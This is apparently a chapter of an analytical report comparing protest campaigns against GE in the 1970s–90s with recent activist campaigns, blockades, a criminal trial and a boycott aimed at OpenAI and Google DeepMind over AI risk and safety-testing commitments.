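The clearest early case of employee protest was at GE, which built both reactors and parts for nuclear weapons. In February 1976 three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned together from its nuclear energy division in San Jose, California. They called in the press and announced that they would work full time for a ballot measure to restrict new reactors in the state.

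Minor, who had designed safety and control systems, said a serious fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had convinced him that some of these systems were inadequate. According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, all three were also upset by American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa, and by India's test of an atomic bomb.

Bridenbaugh's complaint was more specific. He had been reviewing the Mark I, a GE reactor design, and doubted that its containment, the structure meant to hold in steam and radiation, could withstand the pressure if the reactor lost its cooling. In 2011 he told the website of NBC's Today programme that he had wanted some plants shut down until engineers finished the analysis, and that he left because GE and the utilities did not want to do this.

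GE said the three engineers had never raised any broad concern with management, but the engineers said they had told their superiors. Some scientists suspected a political motive. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a California group that taught its members reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes and discussions might have "sensitized" them to the dangers of nuclear plants. A movement had therefore reached these employees through a group they had chosen to join rather than through pickets outside their office.

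Their expertise gave them access to Congress that few protesters could have had. Senator John Pastore, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and had promoted nuclear power for two decades, invited them to testify on 18 February, along with a specialist who had just resigned from the NRC. In *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader took the invitation as evidence that Pastore was worried. But California's voters rejected the ballot measure that June.

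Interest in the engineers revived in 2011, when reactors failed at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan after an earthquake and tsunami. ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011) reported that five of the plant's six reactors were Mark Is. The accident did not necessarily prove the engineers right, since Bridenbaugh said that, as far as he knew, the flaws he had identified had been fixed there at considerable expense. It is unclear whether the resignations hurried those repairs, because GE's engineers already knew of the problem in 1975.

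### INFACT and the hospitals

GE's weapons business attracted a different kind of campaign. INFACT, which had led a long boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula, turned to nuclear weapons in 1984. It began with a dozen manufacturers and settled on GE, which it believed worked on more nuclear weapons systems than any other company. GE's products included neutron generators, which start the chain reaction in a warhead. GE was also the largest consumer products company in military production, according to Multinational Monitor's *General Electric* (1988), so the public could boycott its consumer goods.

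INFACT's boycott of GE began on 12 June 1986, with the aim of getting the company to stop producing and promoting nuclear weapons. INFACT advertised it with a television commercial showing a GE refrigerator full of milk cartons labelled "RADIATION DANGER". GE had won more than $6 billion in defence contracts the year before. In the Los Angeles Times article *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production*, a GE spokesman replied that the company did defence work because it was right to support the government.

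INFACT claimed that more than four million people eventually joined the boycott, but most of them could cost GE only the sale of a light bulb or, occasionally, a refrigerator. Hospitals could cost it far more, because a single scanner could sell for over $2 million, and a few people decided which one to buy. Many hospitals also belonged to churches or religious orders that were open to an appeal about nuclear weapons. In Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001), INFACT's director, Kathryn Mulvey, explained that the group also wanted to create tension inside GE by making people who sold life-saving equipment answer for the company's weapons.

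GE refused to meet INFACT, but Mulvey said the company's chief executive, Jack Welch, flew to Philadelphia by helicopter to talk to religious orders that supported the boycott. She also said GE had prepared briefing books for its medical sales staff. If she is right, GE's managers took the campaign more seriously than they admitted.

In March 1992 INFACT's film *Deadly Deception*, which included former workers' accounts of safety problems at a GE-run nuclear site in New York State, won the Academy Award for best short documentary. Its director, Debra Chasnoff, called for a boycott of GE during the broadcast. Publicity for the boycott was harder to get on NBC, which GE owned. A contributor to the media-watchdog group FAIR recalls that someone from NBC's *Today* asked for the biggest boycott in the country, then said "We can't do that one" on hearing that it was against GE.

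INFACT kept a list of hospitals that had bought from GE's competitors. The first two totals below come from *Diagnostic Imaging*'s *Oscar kicks up GE boycott effort* (1992), and the third comes from the same publication's *GE boycott ends, victory declared*. Mulvey gave the fourth. The last comes from *Boycott stops GE's nuclear weapons business*, which INFACT published after renaming itself Corporate Accountability.

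| Date of the claim | Medical equipment sales GE lost, according to the campaign |
|---|---|
| 1989 | $2.76 million |
| April 1992 | $43 million |
| April 1993 | $50.5 million |
| 2001 | At least $75 million |
| After 2001 | More than $100 million |

The claimed loss has doubled to $100 million since the boycott ended in April 1993. Hospitals may have reported more purchases later, but the 1993 figure is the safest to use because INFACT issued it with a breakdown by type of machine. GE's medical division had revenue of about $3.5 billion a year. If revenue was similar throughout the boycott, the 1993 figure was around 0.2 percent of the division's sales over that period, and $100 million would have been 0.4 percent. Some of the hospitals might have bought from a competitor even without the boycott.

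### Why GE sold its aerospace business

On 23 November 1992 GE announced that it would sell its aerospace business to Martin Marietta, another military contractor, for $3.05 billion. The business employed 37,000 people, had revenue of more than $6 billion a year, and made satellites, radar and sonar as well as weapons parts. The sale closed the following April, and INFACT declared victory and called off the boycott.

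Welch gave a different reason, which was that every GE business had to be first or second in its market or have a way of getting there. A GE spokesman acknowledged that the defence industry's prospects had also played a part, Kramer (1992) reported in *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi*. The Soviet Union had collapsed a year earlier, and analysts expected the Pentagon to buy less.

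Mulvey accepted that the end of the Cold War mattered, but noted that some analysts thought GE could have taken a growing share of the shrinking market. She argued that its decision to leave showed the boycott had changed the balance of costs and benefits. GE's earlier conduct weakens this argument, because in 1987 it had agreed to sell its consumer electronics business, with 31,000 employees and annual sales of more than $3 billion, although no campaign was asking it to. What GE sold in 1992 also fits Welch's explanation better. GE did not need to sell its satellite and radar businesses to end a boycott over nuclear weapons, and it kept its aircraft engine business, which also supplied the military.

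The size of the loss supports the same conclusion. INFACT's figure of $50.5 million is about $7 million a year. Even if aerospace earned only 1 percent on its sales, closing it would have cost GE more than $60 million a year in profit. GE instead sold the business at a price that reflected its expected profits, which brought the concession cost close to zero. In Baron and Diermeier's formula, even a small amount of harm can then change the decision. The boycott may have made GE sell sooner or bargain less hard, although GE said nothing at the time that supports either possibility.

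### Where the weapons work went

Selling a business ends the seller's part in it, but the factories, staff and contracts usually go to the new owner. The Gulf War began three months after Alliant became independent, and the company supplied uranium-tipped anti-tank shells and ammunition for attack aircraft and helicopters. GE still kept an interest in the business it sold, because Martin Marietta paid part of the price with $1 billion of preferred stock and gave GE two seats on its board. Burch's peace magazine article *General Electric on parole* (1993) celebrated the sale but acknowledged that Martin Marietta had taken over the weapons parts.

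Production of neutron generators moved from a plant run by GE to laboratories now run by a Honeywell subsidiary. GE had run the government's Pinellas Plant in Florida, which made the generators, since 1957, according to EECAP's *Pinellas Plant*. Martin Marietta took over the plant at about the time of the sale. After the Cold War the government decided to close it and moved production to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which recruited 84 of the 87 Pinellas workers whose skills it considered critical, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Neutron Generator Facility Opens, Marks a Major Milestone of New Production Mission*. The Honeywell subsidiary could run Sandia until April 2037, Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years* reports. Its parent is the former AlliedSignal, a larger manufacturer that bought the Minneapolis company in 1999 and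 took its name.

The wording of a demand affects whether a company can meet it by selling the business involved. INFACT asked GE to stop making nuclear weapons, and GE did so by selling its weapons business. The Honeywell Project had asked for the plants to be converted, and a change of owner did not convert them. A conglomerate with an AI laboratory could sell it to a buyer who kept training frontier models with the same researchers. A company that makes little except AI models could not sell its laboratory and stay in business. A conditional pause would also cover all the major developers, so fewer companies could take over the work.

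Weapons production did fall in these years, mainly because the government bought less. By early 1993 Alliant had cut its workforce to 5,600 and planned to cut another 1,700 jobs. In ICAN's *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*, a later director of INFACT's successor notes that the United States was building five nuclear bombs a day when the campaign began and none when it ended. Production stopped because the government stopped ordering new warheads, and it would have stopped no matter who owned the plants.

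Former members of the Honeywell Project went on to protest against Alliant, which had taken over Honeywell's cluster bomb business. From 1996 to 2011 they held a vigil outside its headquarters every Wednesday at 7 a.m. and blocked its doors about twice a year. Alliant moved its headquarters from Hopkins to Edina, then to Eden Prairie, and in 2011 to the Washington area. Steve Clemens, one of the protesters, believes they were part of the reason for the last move. Being closer to the Pentagon would also have been a reason.

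Northrop Grumman, one of the world's largest arms manufacturers, acquired the weapons business in 2018. In 2021, 53 years after Davidov's first meeting, it announced that it had stopped making cluster bombs, citing investors' concerns about human rights. The spin-off, by contrast, had passed production to another owner. Northrop Grumman still makes missile guidance kits and automatic cannons outside Minneapolis, and in February 2024 protesters blockaded its site in the suburb of Plymouth.

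## OpenAI: blocked doors, a criminal trial and a customer boycott

In September 2024, a group called Stop AI began blocking the entrance to the offices of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. It had the same difficulty as the Honeywell Project, because the models ran in data centres elsewhere. It also had far fewer people than the thousands who turned out against Honeywell in October 1983. KQED describes Stop AI as mostly a small group who had once shared a house in West Oakland.

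### The split over breaking the law

Stop AI's two founders came from PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute two months earlier had inspired PauseAI's name, and the institute is now the group's largest single funder (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation.

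Elmore's group at first worked with Sam Kirchner, a former engineering technician who was then protesting under the name No AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. PauseAI advertised their joint demonstration outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024 for 4:30 to 6 p.m., around the end of the working day.

Kirchner and another activist, Guido Reichstadter, wanted to chain themselves to the company's doors. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI US makes its volunteers sign an agreement to follow the law and doesn't allow signs that show blood. At protests it assigns someone to check that the crowd isn't obstructing the pavement, according to a statement reposted with a WIRED report. Reichstadter was used to larger risks. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts that in 2022 he fasted for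 two weeks outside the Miami-Dade County mayor's offices over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

The Clamshell Alliance also split over how far to go, but only after it had trained about 2,000 people and filled the armories with arrested protesters. Kirchner and Reichstadter left PauseAI before their first blockade and had to start almost from nothing.

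Stop AI also asked for more than PauseAI did. PauseAI wants a halt to dangerous frontier development, which a company could in principle survive. Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI that surpasses humans and wants the government to shut OpenAI down. In Luders's terms, OpenAI's concession cost was the whole company, so no plausible number of blocked doors could have cost it more than giving in.

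### What a blocked door cost

Stop AI lists three actions in the autumn of 2024, all on weekdays. On 12 September its members blocked the road in front of OpenAI's offices on Third Street, and on 24 September and 21 October they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI building, on Florida Street.

Before the October blockade, one of the organisers explained the reasoning behind it in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. In its announcement, the group claimed that a few people could "very easily stop" the development of AGI through direct pressure, by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The organiser hoped mainly for indirect pressure, and thought a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention, after which many other communities would have to act together to restrict AI.

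Not every Stop AI protest involved breaking the law. The group advertised its 10 January 2025 protest as legal, with only sign-holding planned, and its event page lists 18 attendees.

The best-known blockade took place on 22 February 2025. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group was going to lock the doors, and Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of the main entrance on Third Street. He then sat down in front of it with several others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* reports that police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, which appears to describe the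 same afternoon, reports three arrests, though the group had said at least six people would risk arrest.

It was a Saturday, and KQED notes that OpenAI's offices were closed. The chain therefore did little to the company beyond taking up the time of whoever dealt with the police. The large Seabrook occupation had also begun on a Saturday, but the mass arrests and the dispute over bail gave reporters a reason to stay.

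The weekday blockades could have cost more. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's questions, and the trial evidence that CBS News summarises includes no figure for hours lost or staff sent home, so any estimate rests on assumptions. If each of the three weekday actions kept 500 employees out for two hours, and an hour of their time was worth $200, each action would have cost OpenAI $200,000, and all three $600,000. The real cost was probably much lower, because the October blockade was due to begin at noon, when most people would already have been at their desks, and anyone shut out could have worked elsewhere.

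Reichstadter judged the blockades by a different measure, telling KQED that they had "gotten attention around the world" and had put OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, under a legal summons to testify. The summons came from the criminal case against the blockaders, and that case gave Stop AI more publicity than blocking the doors had.

### The lockdown of November 2025

Kirchner was due in court on 21 November 2025 over the blockades. He didn't appear, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. The same day, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's offices to "murder people". WIRED found a police radio recording that included an allegation that he might have bought weapons.

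OpenAI circulated three photographs of him to its staff. It told them to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Later a senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

Stop AI said in a public statement that earlier that week Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and had renounced nonviolence. Goldman identifies the member as Matthew Hall, whom KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) describes as the group's interim leader. Stop AI said it had expelled Kirchner and told the police it was worried about AI developers' safety. After talking to him, the group did not think he was an immediate danger. On the Friday morning, members found his home unlocked and empty and alerted security staff at the major AI companies. The group said it knew of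 no specific threat.

Kirchner co-founded Stop AI and helped lead its blockades, but the threat is an allegation that no court has tested. Nobody at OpenAI was hurt. Kirchner was still missing in June 2026.

The alert may have damaged Stop AI's standing with employees, the people it most needed to persuade. Employees can put pressure on a company from inside, as the three GE engineers tried to do, but people who have just been advised to hide their badges are unlikely to stop and talk to a protester. Stop AI ended its statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people share Stop AI's fears about AI, called this inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid that the group's co-founder would hurt them.

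### The attack on Altman in April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Within two days police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to Moreno-Gama, for shooting at the house and released them pending investigation.

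Moreno-Gama had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI said he had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, and no evidence made public by mid-April contradicted them. Most of these details come from the groups themselves, which had a strong reason to play down the connection, although investigators can easily check chat logs.

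Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of such groups, told Goldman that Elmore had never advocated violence but was "raising the stakes about doom". She also said that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping people who want regulation or a pause together with people who want to destroy technology by force. He also thought that ignoring people's concerns could push a few of them to extremes.

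Both could be right. Someone who believes AI will soon kill everyone has a stronger motive for violence than someone who fears for a job, and groups that spread the belief can't control how every listener acts on it. But the belief also appears in books, podcasts and public statements by AI executives, including Altman, so Moreno-Gama might have found it without either forum.

The public reaction was less hostile to the attacker than the groups might have expected. According to Transformer, people who work on AI quickly condemned the attack, while strangers on Reddit and Instagram joked about it admiringly, some under their full names. One asked where to contribute to a bail fund. Such comments are a poor guide to public opinion, because people who are quietly appalled seldom post about it. But they suggest that some of the anger at AI executives has little to do with PauseAI or Stop AI.

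Stop AI's members worried about being associated with the attack, according to Valerie Sizemore, one of its five leaders at the time. She thought the attack made nonviolent protest more important, because protest gave people "something other than violence to do". The group announced that it had removed both its founders in 2025. But two months after the announcement, Reichstadter stood beside Kaufmyn at a Stop AI press conference on the steps of City Hall.

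### Arguing necessity

The press conference marked the start of Kaufmyn's trial for the blockade of 22 February 2025. She and her co-defendants had never denied blocking the doors. They planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a more serious harm, such as a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. In California the defendant must show that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to prevent. She must also have reasonably believed that the act was necessary.

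Antinuclear defendants had tried the same argument with little success. In 1978, New Hampshire's supreme court rejected it in a Seabrook occupier's case because lawmakers had already weighed the risks of nuclear power and chosen to allow it. Vermont's supreme court rejected it in a case against protesters at the Vermont Yankee plant because the danger they feared was not imminent. Stop AI had a better answer to the first objection, since no legislature had licensed OpenAI's models. The second was harder to answer because the group had to show that an emergency existed on one particular Saturday.

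The defendants also wanted to use the defence to get Altman into court, so that a jury could hear him questioned about the danger of AI. He had once said that the worst outcome could be "lights out for all of us". In November 2025 a member of their legal team served him with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre, where he was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The stunt made national news. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw the subpoena out, and a judge did so in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

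Stop AI had promised that the trial would be the first in which ordinary jurors considered whether AI might wipe out humanity. When it opened in June 2026, Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came to the group's press conference. Kaufmyn partly blamed the court, which had given her only a few days' notice. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for the defence. The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot.

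The jurors could have believed all of Russell's testimony and still convicted the defendant. The police had offered the protesters a lawful alternative a few feet away, and because the offices were closed, the chain could not have delayed a dangerous model. A weekday blockade would have given her a slightly better argument, but OpenAI's data centres would have kept running then too.

Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. Judge Michael Begert sentenced her to 14, of which she had to serve seven, starting on 14 August. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service, and she had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, a condition that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to challenge. The blockaders had mainly wanted to interfere with OpenAI's business, but the conviction for interfering with a business was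 the only one that did not stand. Mishaan said that Begert had dismissed that charge because of concerns about free speech, as Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports.

Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. Kirchner had been missing since the day he failed to appear in court. Police had arrested Reichstadter again in December 2025 outside OpenAI, where he was apparently violating a court order to stay away, and the county jail at first held him without bond. He was free by June, but neither of Gazetteer SF's reports on Kaufmyn's case mentions a verdict or dismissal in Reichstadter's. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* says that Kaufmyn is believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting the development of AI. This is plausible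 if "imprisoned" means serving a sentence after conviction, since Reichstadter had already been jailed while awaiting trial.

The Honeywell Project's members did much better at trial, and there were enough of them that they could hope to overload the courts. One defendant who spent seven days in jail put no strain on San Francisco's courts. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end".

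### The boycott and the Washington sit-in

A campaign called QuitGPT tries to put indirect pressure on OpenAI by urging customers to give up ChatGPT, much as INFACT tried to do with its boycott of GE. QuitGPT has the advantage of targeting the product its campaigners object to, whereas INFACT had to ask people to give up GE products such as refrigerators to protest against warheads.

A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. If about 830 such subscribers left for a year, the lost revenue would equal the cost of the time OpenAI lost to one weekday blockade, under the generous assumptions above. If a million left, the company would lose $240 million. A boycott can therefore cost OpenAI far more than a blockade, and joining one carries no risk of jail.

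However, the number of people who sign up for a boycott is a poor measure of how much money the company loses. Someone who gives up the free version takes away much less revenue than a paying subscriber, and OpenAI no longer has to pay to answer that person's questions. Some subscribers cancel and come back, and others would have left anyway. INFACT claimed millions of supporters, but they barely reduced GE's sales of medical equipment. A customer who moves to another company's chatbot also helps pay for that company's next model. That may suit campaigners who object to OpenAI in particular, but it doesn't help those who want the whole industry to stop.

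On 10 August 2026, QuitGPT and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, took their protest to Washington. More than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building, where OpenAI has a lobbying office, and unfurled a banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future". After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

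The students' two-hour sit-in in a lobby did OpenAI almost no harm, but they were mainly addressing politicians. Some carried signs reading "OpenAI bought my Senator", and the organisers said the protest was one of many held that month, in more than 20 states, to urge politicians to "Dump Big Tech". Raya Gupta, one of the students, talked about jobs after college, clean drinking water and money in elections, but not extinction. These worries can attract many more people than Stop AI has reached, though such a coalition may find it harder to agree on what it wants from OpenAI.

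Stop AI was also turning to politicians, though as recently as April Sizemore had told Goldman that the group was still focused on protesting at AI companies' headquarters. Kaufmyn said that even before the court ordered her to stay away from OpenAI, she and her fellow organisers had begun demonstrating outside San Francisco's City Hall, because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to start with Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's board of supervisors, whom she knew from her years at City College. A city board can pass resolutions and lobby the state, but it can't impose a worldwide ban or license a model. Elliot Callender, a protest organiser who had spent more than a month demonstrating in front of OpenAI, chose a more powerful legislature, and by October he was planning actions at the US Capitol, according to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco*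 (2026).

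## Google DeepMind: a broken promise, a letter from legislators and a hunger strike

In Britain, PauseAI protested at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and still runs from London. It wanted the company to keep a promise that Google had already made, which was far less than Stop AI asked for. Within two months of the protest, PauseAI took its complaint to legislators.

### What Google signed

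On 21 May 2024, Google and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The commitments are voluntary, and no regulator enforces them. The later dispute was about three of their eight numbered paragraphs, quoted here from an archive copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

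| Paragraph | What the company undertakes to do | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks, including before deploying it, and consider the results of internal and outside evaluations | "as appropriate" |
| VII | Be open with the public about how it carries out the other commitments | "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" disproportionately |
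| VIII | Explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, help to assess the risks | "how, if at all" |

Paragraph I requires a company to assess risks before deployment, but the company only "should" consider what outside evaluators find. The words "if at all" in Paragraph VIII allow a company to use no outside testers, but the company must still disclose that it used none.

The commitments set no deadline for publishing a safety report and don't define deployment. They also don't oblige Google to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). They refer to a company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States.

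Google had made a similar promise at the White House in July 2023, when it agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every major new model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. It did not publish a model card, the document in which it usually describes a model's safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that a week later Google had still not published the report, and had not answered when asked whether AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model.

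The information came out in stages over the next five months. Most of these dates come from TIME, and the June date comes from *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | What Google released or disclosed |
|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, labelled "experimental" |
| 16 April | A short model card with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | A 17-page document with specific test results, which mentions outside testers but does not name them |
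| Late June | A longer technical report |
| 29 August | The names of three outside testers, and the fact that AISI received the model only after its release |

Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, defended the delay in early April. She said Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card when the finished version came out. But days earlier Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

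The word "deployment" mattered for outside testing too. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares companies' practices, partly from their own answers to a survey. For Google, the fullest access it lists for any outside tester was to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled "05-06", apparently for 6 May. By then the public had been using the model for six weeks. Testing in May came before deployment only if deployment means the release of the finished product. (The institute funds PauseAI, but the label comes from Google.)

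Google's clearest breach was of paragraph VIII, because for months it would not say whether governments had tested the model. The case under paragraph I is weaker, because Google says it ran its own tests before the release, and the promise to consider outsiders' results lets Google judge what is appropriate. Publishing the model card weeks after the model broke no stated deadline, though few people would read a promise to report on a model as allowing that delay.

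Some people who worry about AI risk thought PauseAI had chosen the wrong campaign. They argued that Meta and xAI published less than Google did, and that a release-day deadline might lead companies to rush their tests. They also thought the models that companies use internally before release were the greater danger. PauseAI's supporters replied that the delay mattered mainly as evidence that nobody outside Google had tested the model in time. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had singled out Google because it was nearby.

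### From a mock trial to Parliament

On 30 June 2025, PauseAI held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's London office, near King's Cross station. PauseAI's event page lists 129 attendees, but that figure counts registrations. The group called it its biggest protest yet. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* describes the organisers' ultimate goal as a moratorium on frontier AI development, but they told people to come with a simpler message: "Stick to your commitments."

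The protest came too late to have caused Google to publish the model card or the April test results. Journalists and AI policy experts had been pressing Google for both since the spring. The remaining dispute was over who had tested the model and when, and what Google would do next time.

PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their members of Parliament and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) appeared on 29 August with 60 signatures, and three more people have signed since. It accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and made the same three demands as the June protest:

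1. Treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. Name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and say exactly when they do so.

The press described the signatories as 60 UK parliamentarians, which is accurate but makes them sound more powerful than they were. Of the 63 now listed, 14 sit in the House of Commons, about 2 percent of its members. Another 22 sit in the House of Lords, including two bishops and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne. The other 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have little say over AI companies.

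Google also faced little risk of a new law. In 2024 Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, had said on the campaign trail that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI so as to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. The signatories could embarrass Google but could not restrict it, because there was no licence for them to hold up, as there had been for Suffolk County at Shoreham.

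Still, the legislators' names made it easier to get the story published. PauseAI gave the letter to TIME before publication, and TIME asked Google again about government testing. A spokesperson replied that the company was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google then named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the outside experts that had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also said that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March.

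This is the best evidence that the campaign changed something. Google avoided the question in April but answered it in August, when it came from a reporter who had the letter signed by 60 legislators. The answer was also awkward for Google because it showed that AISI's "safety checks" had not come before the release. In terms of Luders's two costs, Google gave up almost nothing by answering, so a little embarrassment was enough to get an answer.

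### Gemini 3 Pro and the institute's early access

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, that November. PauseAI UK has since pointed out, as part of its track record, that AISI got access to this model before release, a couple of months after legislators complained in their letter about the previous one.

Google's own launch announcement, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, supports the claim about access. A section signed by Hassabis and a colleague states that the company "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and again names Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It doesn't specify how long AISI had the model, which version it received or what it found.

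The sections on outside testing in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) identify the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)". They say these evaluators tested a similar, earlier version of the model, which suggests the testing took place before the release. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited Google for publishing safety results along with the model this time, but was disappointed that the report did not name the testers.

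The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023 and has shared the results mostly with governments and AI companies. Because so much of its work is private, outsiders can't easily tell which models it saw before release.

So AISI probably did get early access, but the order of events is the only evidence that the letter was a reason for it. There are several other possible reasons:

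- Google may have gone back to its usual practice. Nolan and Kahn report that it had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that Google DeepMind has worked with AISI to test its most capable models since November 2023.
- European rules were changing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google agreed to sign in July 2025, calls for independent outside evaluators to assess a model's "systemic risk", with some exceptions. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro uses the same term when it describes what the company learned from outside testers.
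- Google had a technical reason to want more testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Gemini 3 Pro was better at hacking.
- Google and AISI were working more closely together. They announced a wider research partnership on 11 December, and talks about it may well have been under way when Google shared Gemini 3 Pro.
- Google had faced criticism in the press since April, before PauseAI protested at its door.

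None of these explanations rules out the letter as a cause. The first doesn't explain why Google departed from its practice for Gemini 2.5 Pro and then returned to it, and the European code calls for outside evaluators but doesn't require AISI to be one of them. Hassabis had also just received a public complaint about this subject from 60 legislators in the country where his company is based. But giving AISI a model a few weeks early is a small concession for Google, so any of these reasons could have been enough. An internal email or an official's account might show when Google decided and why. Without one, the letter is a plausible contributing cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it mattered.

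Google also partly met the letter's other demands. It published the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro with the model, even though it called the release a "preview", a label it might once have used as a reason to publish the report later. The launch announcement named AISI and three private testers but gave no dates for their work. The second demand remained largely unmet, because publishing one report promptly does not set a timeline for all future models.

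Some of the work on these changes probably began before the letter. Google DeepMind dates the third version of its safety framework to 22 September 2025, 24 days after the letter appeared, and a company is unlikely to draft and approve such a document that quickly.

The campaign had a clearer effect on the legislators. Several MPs who signed the letter spoke that December in a parliamentary debate on AI safety, which PauseAI UK had proposed and helped organise.

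### The hunger strike

On 5 September 2025, a week after the letter appeared, Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in support of Guido Reichstadter's fast outside Anthropic in San Francisco. Denys Sheremet came from Amsterdam to join him. Both had backgrounds in AI, and Trazzi had made a documentary about a Californian AI bill.

Accounts differ on who started first. Dazed, which visited on the fourth day, reports that Sheremet had joined Trazzi the day before. Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* says Sheremet led the strike from 5 September and Trazzi joined briefly. Trazzi announced his fast online on 5 September, so Dazed is more likely to be right. Trazzi stopped on medical advice after about a week, and Sheremet continued.

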